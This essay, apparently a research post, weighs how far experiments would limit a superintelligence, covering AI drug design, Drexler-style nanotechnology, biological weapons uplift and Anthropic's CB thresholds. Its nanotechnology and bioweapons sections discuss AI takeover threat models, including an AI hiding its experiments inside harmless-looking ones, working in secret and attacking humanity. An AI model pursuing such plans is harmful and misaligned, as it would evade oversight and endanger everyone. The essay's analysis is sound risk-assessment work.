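Anthropic said in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* that "protein binders are not drugs." A drug also has to be stable, reach the right part of the body and avoid harming the patient. Biohub, a research organisation, says that a single binder candidate typically takes three to four years to develop before human trials can begin. Its software can cut the initial search to days, but the search is only part of that work.

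Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the AI-derived drug that has come furthest by this route. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's software analysed existing data to pick out a protein called TNIK as a target, then proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, and reaching the first trial in people took less than 30 months.

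In a trial that Xu, Ren and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

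Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, on September 9, 2026, more than four years after human trials began. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the whole process to about ten or eleven years. Even an AI that designed the drug instantly would have saved only about a seventh of that time. Part of the delay comes from raising money, recruiting patients and satisfying regulators, but the disease also develops slowly, so doctors have to wait to see whether patients improve.

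*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) is the best-known count of success rates and covers trials up to 2023. In Phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dosage, 21 of 24 AI-derived drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with the usual industry rate of 40–65%. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to help patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

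If this pattern holds in larger samples, it would make sense. Chemists have tested many thousands of molecules for toxicity and for how the body absorbs them, so a model can learn which molecules are likely to be safe. But a drug's benefit to patients depends on whether its target drives the disease in people, and for a new target there may be hardly any data on that until someone runs the trial.

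## Molecular nanotechnology

Unlike a drug designer, a designer of nanomachines could choose every part. But hardly anyone has built or measured anything like the proposed machines, whereas biologists have measured proteins for decades.

### Designing machines before anyone can build them

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed assemblers, molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in chosen positions, building a product piece by piece according to a plan. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so a few could quickly become a huge number. Drexler expected the first assemblers to be made of protein, because cells already make protein machines, and to build tougher successors.

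Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes gears, belts and mechanical arms made of stiff, diamond-like material, and calculates how they would perform. Nobody had the tools to make them. Drexler called this approach exploratory engineering, in which the designer relies only on well-established physics and leaves enough margin that the device should work even if the calculations are somewhat wrong.

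For example, heat makes every part of a small machine jiggle, and a textbook formula gives the typical size of the movement:

typical displacement = √(kT/s)

Here kT is the thermal energy, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and s is the part's stiffness. Thermal motion displaces an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. If the possible sites for a molecule are 0.25 nanometres apart, the arm will place it at the wrong one less than once in a billion tries. If the arm is really half as stiff, the error rate rises to about one in 70,000. A cautious designer would therefore aim for 20 newtons per metre, which would keep the error rate below one in a billion even if the arm turned out half as stiff as intended.

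Drexler returned to the subject in *Radical Abundance* (2013), which a reader quotes in the comments on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. He argues that scientists look for the unknown while engineers avoid it, or add a safety margin when they can't. Aircraft wings stay on without a perfect theory of how aluminium fails because engineers allow for flaws, cracks and errors in their own calculations. Engineers can also contain unpredictable behaviour so that it doesn't stop a system from working. For example, a tap works even though the turbulence in its pipe is impossible to predict in detail.

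He also points out that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks. This supports both sides of the dispute. Engineers can build a lot from a few measured properties without experimenting on the finished structure. But someone had to measure those properties first, and no such tables exist for most of the parts in *Nanosystems*.

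The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines could not work. In a published debate with Drexler in 2003, he argued that controlling a reaction would take too many "fingers" to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they should. Drexler replied that his machines would position molecules already bonded to a tool, rather than grip single atoms, and that the shape of the tool would favour one reaction over the others.

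### What a superintelligence would have to get right

Yudkowsky used Drexler's machines as his standard example in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), an essay listing reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. In the plan, which is much like the one he later described on Bankless, made-to-order proteins would form a simple factory, which would build the real nanomachines. He presented this as the least that such an AI could do, and he thought detailed analysis had already shown that nanotechnology could physically achieve at least that much.

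Exploratory engineering supports only part of this claim. It can show that a finished machine would work, but it doesn't show how to build it with existing tools. In the one-shot version, every intermediate machine also has to work the first time, including the protein machines, which are softer and harder to analyse than Drexler's gears.

Enthusiasts have also been badly wrong about the timing. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and he reported that Drexler had been suggesting 2015.

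### The case against one-shot design

*Contra EY* appeared a week after Yudkowsky's essay, and *Making Nanobots* followed in 2023. *Making Nanobots* claims that nobody could design a new, non-biological, self-copying nanomachine without experiments on how its parts behave. It doesn't claim that nanomachines are impossible. The post also answers four objections.

Some complex machines work the first time they are built. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board, have it made and expect it to run. The author explains that this is possible because manufacturers have studied the chips thoroughly and built them to behave predictably. Nanomachines do not yet have such components.

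An AI might simulate everything instead of running experiments. The author accepts that known physics probably describes a working nanomachine completely, but argues that the calculation would be far too large. A reader answered that designers need computationally demanding simulations only for the basic parts. Transistor designers model the flow of charge in detail, and circuit designers then treat each transistor as a simple unit. The AI could check a fast method against a slow, accurate one, or against published measurements such as how water responds to heating. This answer is good for parts that resemble something chemists have already studied, but weaker for unfamiliar parts, where there may be no measurement to compare with and the accurate method may be too slow to run.

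The AI could also start from biology, which is full of self-copying machines. The author agrees that this solves the copying problem but thinks it would still take a lot of research to make cells communicate and carry out complex instructions.

Finally, the AI might hide its experiments inside harmless-looking ones. The author replies that unrelated experiments would reveal very little, because the AI needs information specific to nanomachines. In the comments, the author compares this to particle physics, where researchers had to build accelerators because they could learn nothing about high energies from noise in other measurements.

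Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold in response. The post's author replied that proteins are unusually easy because they all consist of the same few building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape is not the same as knowing what it does.

### Redundancy, self-correction and weak clues

The reader who quoted Drexler defended one-shot design in the most detail. This reader would not have bet either way at even odds on whether a superintelligence could do it, but leaned towards yes if forced to choose.

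The reader argued that the AI could try many designs at once and would need only one to succeed. The author thought that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail, because the necessary data don't exist. Who is right depends on whether the designs would fail for the same reason. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of working, independent of the others, at least one of 10,000 will almost certainly work. But if all of them rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, the chance of any success is at most 50% however many designs the AI tries, just as repeating a measurement doesn't remove a systematic error.

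The reader also suggested that the machine could run built-in experiments and correct its own design, so that no results have to go back to the AI. This would avoid the delays of human laboratories, but the machine would still have to collect new data. The first version would also have to work well enough to run the tests.

The third suggestion was that a mind that makes very few errors could combine many pieces of subtle, noisy evidence from across science until together they were overwhelming, and could test its reasoning by predicting data it already had. The reader argued that calling this impossible is like saying in the 1500s that nobody would ever know what the Sun is made of because nobody could go there for a sample.

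People learned what the Sun is made of without visiting it, by splitting sunlight into its colours and comparing the pattern with the light from heated elements in a laboratory. The example shows that an indirect measurement can replace a direct one that seems necessary, but not that old data would have been enough. Weak clues also have to be relevant to the question, and a million papers on other molecules may barely help predict how an untested one behaves.

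### Ten months on diamond

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into how far researchers had actually got. "Diamondoid" normally refers to a family of small, stiff cages of carbon and hydrogen, though nanotechnology enthusiasts also use it for other stiff materials. The proposed way to build with it is mechanosynthesis, which means using mechanical force to bring reactive molecules together in exact positions.

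In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. All the publications titotal found on the project's list were theoretical. One analysed a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, then ripping your hand away.

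The density functional theory calculations showed that the tool was stable by itself. But two tools that touched could fuse, and a tool could also tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbour and become useless. Bonding the carbon to the diamond released about 3 electronvolts (eV), so that step would happen easily. Leaving the carbon there was harder, because pulling it off the diamond took less energy than detaching the tool from it. In a simulation of the atoms' motion, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version always failed. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

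titotal was suspicious of the later result. A reader suggested in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, that the first analysis had left out the energy of the atoms' vibrations, which could change which outcome is favoured. Without an experiment on diamond, it is hard to know which simulation to believe.

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had earlier written a detailed critique of the idea. His team began work in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurry images of the surface. The microscope's tip was hard to repair once it lost its shape, and good diamond surfaces were hard to prepare. Since the researchers couldn't see individual atoms clearly, they would not have known whether a reaction had worked. They switched to silicon, where they flipped a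 pair of atoms back and forth mechanically.

titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all. Moriarty noted that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Another reader replied that at least two private companies were still working on the problem.

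### Placing carbon on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has published papers co-written by Freitas and Merkle, has since made a good deal of progress. It uses the scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by bringing a fine tip close to it and measuring a tiny electric current. Physicists have moved single atoms with such microscopes since 1990, when a team at IBM spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms. But they rarely know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so the tip is hard to use as a reliable chemical tool.

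Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by reversing the arrangement. Their moving probe ends in a flat piece of crystalline silicon, and tall molecules on the opposite surface act as the tips. Each molecule has a cage like the smallest diamondoid, but with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs hold the molecule to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms points upwards, capped by a protective iodine atom.

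To carry out a reaction, the researchers:

1. Find a molecule that is standing upright, and use it to take a picture of the silicon.
2. Remove the iodine with a voltage, which leaves a highly reactive carbon end.
3. Line the molecule up with the chosen atom and switch the voltage off.
4. Push the two surfaces together and pull them apart, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper each time until something changes.
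5. Move to a fresh molecule and photograph the result.

They used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site, then used the molecule to leave its pair of carbon atoms there. They placed nine pairs in an X, and also stacked one pair on another to make a four-carbon chain. In one sequence they built two such chains side by side in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%.

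All four steps would succeed in a row about 70% of the time. A structure that needed 100 steps, each with a 93% chance of success, would come out right about once in a thousand attempts unless the researchers could fix mistakes along the way. They may be able to fix some mistakes. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface and the next removed it.

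These experiments make part of the 2023 verdict out of date, though the carbon sits on silicon and nobody has yet built with diamond in this way. *Mechanosynthesis* (2026), an article in a cryonics newsletter, argues that they also answer Smalley's objection, because the tools do release what they carry. That seems right for these few reactions. The newsletter's readers have a stake in nanotechnology because they hope it will one day repair frozen bodies, but the article openly describes the limits of the work. Each tool changes when it reacts and must be reloaded or replaced, the work goes one step at a time, and no other laboratory has repeated it.

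### How well calculation predicted the reactions

The three CBN papers also make it possible to compare calculations with results, which was never possible in the diamond project. The table lists four reactions on silicon.

| Reaction | What the calculations showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling off a hydrogen atom | Transfer releases about 2 eV, and the barrier vanishes at close range | 27 of 28 |
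| Leaving a carbon pair on a prepared site | The two bonds that might break differ by only 0.06 eV | 184 of 197 |
| Leaving a carbon pair on bare silicon | The two bonds differ by only 0.03 eV | 107 of 197 |
| Pulling a silicon atom off bare silicon with a redesigned tool | The tool's own bond is about 0.3 eV stronger than before | 163 of 163 |

When the calculated margin was large, the reaction went as expected. In the second row, the margin was too small to be useful. The carbon pair is bonded to both the tool's germanium atom and the silicon surface, and pulling back the tool must break one of the two bonds. The calculation showed the germanium bond as slightly stronger, which would leave the carbon on the tool. In the experiment, the germanium bond nearly always broke. The energy difference of 0.06 eV, about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, is well within the usual error of such calculations.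 Cowie and colleagues did get the right outcome from a fuller simulation of the tool's movement, but they published it together with the experiment, so it wasn't a test of prediction.

On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues note that the product is hard to predict because the bonds are nearly equal in strength and their model has limits. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, expecting a stronger bond to favour pulling out silicon, and also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 trials at 77 kelvin. Even with no failures in these trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, which would be far too high for a machine with millions of parts.

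The redesign is a small success for Drexler's way of working. The researchers could choose a tool that avoided the near-tie, so they didn't need to calculate it more accurately. A superintelligence could do the same much more systematically by searching millions of possible tools for reactions with wide margins. But it would still have to know which effects its calculations leave out. Cowie and colleagues sometimes got an unwanted carbon structure while building the second chain, and have two explanations for it that they can't yet tell apart.

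### From proteins to harder materials

Yudkowsky's route starts with proteins, for which the existing data are much better. AI-designed proteins now often bind their targets in the first round of tests. Researchers have also folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and tested a DNA device against tumours in mice. titotal describes a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down elsewhere. He found DNA the most promising direction, since biology has already produced tiny machines that copy themselves.

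But sticking to a target is much simpler than building something. A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* recalled that Drexler had imagined enzymes making aircraft parts, while enzymes are actually used in things like detergents, food and drug manufacture.

The step from protein machines to diamond-like ones is probably the weakest part of the one-shot plan. titotal asks how a protein machine would keep two sticky tools apart, and why a floppy protein would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. The CBN experiments make the step look even harder. They need an extremely good vacuum and temperatures of 77 kelvin or lower, whereas proteins normally work in warm water, where a reactive carbon end would quickly react with whatever was nearest. A superintelligence might find a gentler chemistry that works in water and still produces stiff materials, but the CBN results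 would provide little evidence about whether that chemistry works.

### Unmeasured facts and hard calculations

In a discussion below the essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told titotal that the useful question is what would hold back a million superintelligences working for a few years. He doubted that the limit would be a lack of clever ideas, and was torn between experimental data and computing power. He guessed a 50% chance that they would produce some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, at least for an AI working in secret, because it would have to rely on people in laboratories or spend years building an automated laboratory.

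Some LessWrong readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* objected that slow progress by a few human scientists is no evidence of how fast a superintelligence would work. Another asked what could count as evidence, if not the physical difficulty of the task. The field's slow progress is weak evidence about a superintelligence's speed, since it has been tiny and badly funded. It is better evidence of how little information exists for an AI to read.

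Noise in existing data accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. Removing the noise from the blurry pictures of diamond would not have revealed how a carbon pair reacts with the surface, because the team never got as far as trying that reaction. Nobody has taken measurements for most of the proposed parts. Even where measurements exist, an AI may not have access to them. CBN treats the data behind the June 2026 paper as its intellectual property and has not released them.

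Many of the missing answers follow from known physics, so in principle an AI could calculate them. The germanium tool has about 185 electrons. If computing needs grow as they did in the neural-network calculations on small molecules, an accurate treatment of the tool alone would take about 2,600 times as much computing as benzene. That is a lot, but a better method could make it practical. Simulating the tool, the surface and their motion together would take far more computing, and simulating a whole factory would be infeasible without approximations. The AI would then have to trust those approximations for materials on which nobody had tested them.

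## Biological weapons

Nanotechnologists lack data mostly because nobody has built the machines. Biologists have studied disease for well over a century, and some natural organisms already kill people in large numbers. How well the argument from noise applies to biological weapons therefore depends on what the weapon must do and whether it must be new.

### Three claims about weapons

The commenter in the Bankless thread began with weapons that could kill the whole species, but a few messages later concluded that "garage bioweapons aren't possible". Three claims are easy to run together here:

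- Nobody could make a weapon that kills every human without a lot of new data.
- Nobody could make any novel biological weapon without new data.
- Nobody could cause a catastrophe with already known biological dangers without new data.

The case for needing new data is strongest for a weapon meant to kill the whole species, because it would have to work on everyone. Suppose researchers find that something is true of all 1,000 people they study. By a standard statistical rule, the share of exceptions in the wider population could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 25 million people worldwide. This estimate also assumes that the 1,000 were a random sample of everyone alive, which is never true of medical studies. People differ in their biology and in how and where they live, so one wrong assumption could leave a whole population unharmed.

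Past epidemics don't fill this gap. The Black Death, among the worst on record, killed perhaps half the people in Europe, and no epidemic has come close to killing everyone. Data on one that does is therefore missing rather than noisy, and more precise versions of the measurements in medical journals would not supply it. Laboratory experiments might not supply all of it either, since they can't reproduce what billions of people would do. The commenter may have been too cautious on this point, because even many new experiments might leave the designer of such a weapon unsure that it would work.

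A novel weapon could cause a catastrophe without affecting most people, so its makers could tolerate much larger gaps in their knowledge. Existing data can also support some new designs, as they did for AI-designed proteins, although those still needed laboratory tests. A novel weapon would probably need some new data, but it is much less clear that it would need a lot. A well-funded team with its own laboratory could also collect data as it worked.

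Noise and missing data matter least for known dangers, because natural outbreaks and past weapons programmes have already provided the evidence that new experiments would otherwise be needed to get. Pandemics that nobody designed have killed tens of millions of people in little more than a century. Someone who wanted to repeat a known disaster would still face obstacles such as skill, materials, secrecy and the law, but wouldn't have to discover anything.

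The respondent in the 2023 thread made roughly this point by suggesting that an ordinary virus would be deadly enough. This doesn't refute the claim about species-killing weapons, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because an AI trying to remove humanity from power wouldn't have to kill everyone with a single weapon and could keep learning after a first attack.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

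Many experts who doubt that biological weapons are easy to make point to a different obstacle, tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people pick up from practice and colleagues and find hard to put into words, such as how bread dough should feel when it is ready to bake. An AI that has only read about a technique lacks this knowledge. But somebody already has it, so a person working with the AI could hire that expert or practise until the technique worked. Practising takes laboratory time, but the person doesn't have to discover anything new to science.

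Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, describes the opposing view, which he had often presented in lectures, that scientific advances have reduced the skill a weapon maker needs and that dangerous organisms are easy to find in nature. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction forecast an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed. This single missed forecast is weak evidence that the commission overlooked some of the difficulties.

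In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article in International Security, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded that past weapons programmes could fail even when they had gathered the right information and expertise. Success also depended on how they organised the work, how well managers ran it, and whether scientists could learn from one another. She found this in the large American and Soviet programmes and in two smaller ones, run by South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Secrecy made the problem worse, because people who have to hide their work can't freely share what they know.

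Ouagrham-Gormley developed the argument in a book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), which describes weapons development as slow, expensive and rarely able to meet its goals, however much a government spends. She based this on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. One reason she gives is that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, which makes specialised experience more valuable.

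This is good evidence that written information alone has not been enough, but it comes from a handful of programmes. A programme can also fall far short of its goals and still produce something very dangerous. The evidence is about human organisations, whereas copies of an AI could share everything they learned, and would not resign or keep useful tricks from one another. If an AI did the planning, a group might need fewer experts and therefore less management, although people or robots would still have to do the laboratory work.

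Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, doesn't expect AI to remove the barrier. In a podcast summarised by the university (2024), she argues that new tools create problems of their own, which take new kinds of expertise to solve. This has often been true of laboratory equipment, but the argument is weaker for an AI that can explain how to use the other tools, and weaker still if the AI can operate them.

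In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite the historical example of a Norwegian extremist who used complex chemistry to make a bomb. They believe that language can convey most of what a technical project needs if someone breaks the work down properly. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about laboratory work with a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon.

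The Norwegian case shows that at least one determined person managed difficult technical work, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. It also involved chemistry, while Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends partly on the unpredictability of living things. A beginner needs accurate instructions to succeed, but getting them from an AI model may not be enough.

Others share some of Brent and McKelvey's concern. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the most immediate way AI could increase misuse of biology is by lowering barriers for inexperienced people. The report predicts that AI models will replace some of the know-how that scientists used to acquire over decades.

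### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the work of making a known kind of virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

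Participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the techniques. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed the three core tasks.

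| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on the individual tasks. Both the researchers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They had also expected far more people to succeed without AI than did.

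With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each one. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but is consistent with a modest one.

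Some results support the idea that tacit knowledge matters. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did no better. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

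But more than half of each group completed one task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge is apparently a smaller barrier to some techniques than experts assume, even without AI.

The trial partially tests Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, with newer models than they used. It suggests that good advice on a screen doesn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It can't rule out success by an unusually determined person, since participants worked only 20 hours a week and could not study the subject at home. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

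The trial doesn't test the argument from noise, because the techniques were already known to work and the researchers could check each result against a correct answer. Participants who failed couldn't carry out a known procedure, even though the scientific record contained the facts they needed. The trial therefore provides evidence about known dangers, but almost none about whether an AI could discover something new.

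The study is also weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. Most of the work used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have released several stronger generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because users are becoming more skilled and future systems may connect to automated laboratory equipment.

### How Anthropic judges its models

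Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, defines the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. They correspond roughly to the claims about known dangers and novel weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a weapon that is not new but could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the rare human experts whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main barrier to novel weapons.

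Anthropic thus sees expertise, rather than data, as the main obstacle to novel weapons. This is consistent with the claim that such weapons need new experiments, because the imagined team has the resources to run them. Leading specialists are valuable largely because they know which experiment to do next and what the result means. A model could therefore cross the higher threshold even if the argument from noise were entirely correct. Neither threshold requires a weapon that could kill all humans.

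The focus on experts is fairly recent. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the higher threshold previously covered any significant help with novel weapons. He objects that the new wording is harder to meet and rests on the assumption that a shortage of world-leading specialists is the only important bottleneck. If he is right, a model could make a novel weapon considerably easier to develop without reaching CB-2.

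In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution. Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. The CB-2 judgement has also become less certain. Anthropic also decided that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

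The case against CB-2 rests mainly on the opinions of experts who worked with the models. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1's help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated one of these models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers complained that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, presented guesses as established figures, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

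Another Anthropic test gave a more worrying result. Five biologists, each working with an expert on AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists in other fields, and one non-specialist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In this exercise at least, the model made up for most of the missing expertise.

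A LessWrong post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three gave ratings on chemical weapons. Anthropic also reported no independent check of the CB-2 judgement, though it gave outside evaluators access to the model to study other risks.

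More experts would make the ratings more reliable, but they would still be scoring plans on paper, because nobody can responsibly build a weapon to test one. If a plan depends on a fact that nobody has measured, the experts can only score how plausible the plan looks. These tests can show whether a model reasons like an expert, but they can't determine how many experiments a novel weapon would take.

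The concern also applies to trained scientists. They already have much of the practical skill that the novices in the trial lacked, so a model's knowledge may be more useful to them. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos for biology, while the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has stronger biological safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes some of the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan so far has scored above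 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision because the improvement over earlier models was modest. He was not convinced that the same method would give advance warning of a step change, which he expects when somebody finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. That could happen after a model's release, through better tools or a better way of using it. He also complained that Anthropic had not made clear which results would have led it to decide that the model had crossed the threshold.

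## How far better reasoning reduces the experiments needed

A leading specialist saves a laboratory a lot of time by knowing which experiments are worth running. An AI that was much better at this might need far fewer experiments, even if it could never do without them. According to the argument's last premise, this reduction could not be large.

### Faster thinking and fewer experiments

Suppose that experiments take up 60% of the time a project needs and thinking takes the other 40%. An AI that thinks infinitely fast removes the 40%, so the project finishes 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. If the AI also chooses so well that it needs only a tenth of the experiments, they take 6% of the original time and the project finishes 16.7 times as fast. In general,

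speed-up = 1 ÷ (T/a + E/b)

where T and E are the shares of time that go on thinking and experiments, a is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and b is how many times fewer experiments the project needs. Computer engineers use a similar formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a whole program gains when one part of it runs faster.

Most of the possible gain from better reasoning comes from running fewer experiments. Scientists spend most of their time waiting for experiments, which shows that thinking faster isn't enough, but a sceptic also has to show that better reasoning can't reduce the number of experiments needed.

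The formula assumes that the laboratory runs its experiments one after another. If it can run a hundred at once, doing fifty instead saves money but no time. The time then depends on the number of rounds, meaning batches that can't start until the previous batch's results are in.

### Choosing a test for its information

A test is informative if its result is hard to predict. When every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, the expected information from a yes-or-no test is

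p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

where p is the probability, before the test, that the answer will be yes. This is highest when p is one half, and then the test gives one bit. A test with only a one in 1,000 chance of a yes gives about 0.011 bits on average.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 blood samples and knows that exactly one is infected. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits of information, and a yes-or-no test gives at most one bit, so no plan can guarantee success with fewer than ten tests. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. But if the test also works on mixtures, the clinic can find the infected sample in ten tests by mixing drops from 500 samples, testing the mixture to see which half contains the infection, and repeating this on the infected half until one sample is left.

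The clinic can also run all the tests at the same time. It can number the samples from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit from all the samples that have a 1 in that place. Reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative as a 0 gives the number of the infected sample.

Noise makes the search longer but doesn't prevent it. If each test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides at most 0.53 bits of information, like the bad phone line, so the clinic needs at least 19 tests.

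In many problems, candidates can't be tested together. A metallurgist can't melt 1,000 candidate alloys together to find out whether one is strong. The only way to save tests is to know enough about metals to start with the alloys most likely to be strong. Greater intelligence could help in both kinds of problem, by inventing cleverer tests or making better guesses.

Machines have been choosing experiments in this way for about two decades. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot his team built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, each with a probability. It chose and ran experiments to discriminate between the hypotheses, then revised the probabilities. King calls Adam the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through such a cycle.

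The method works only if the right hypothesis is on the list. DeBardeleben warns that an efficient system could use all its resources to refine one mistaken view, because the projects it ranks highly may all share the same false assumption. He suggests that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn such assumptions. He also wants every request for an experiment to explain how either result would change the plan, which is a practical way to catch uninformative tests.

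In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this concern. They asked 12 leading AI models to generate hypotheses in two scientific fields, and the answers converged on similar ideas. They also cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory ruled out. He was right and later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result. That is a guess, but many human experts did dismiss the result.

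### Luuk's model of intelligence

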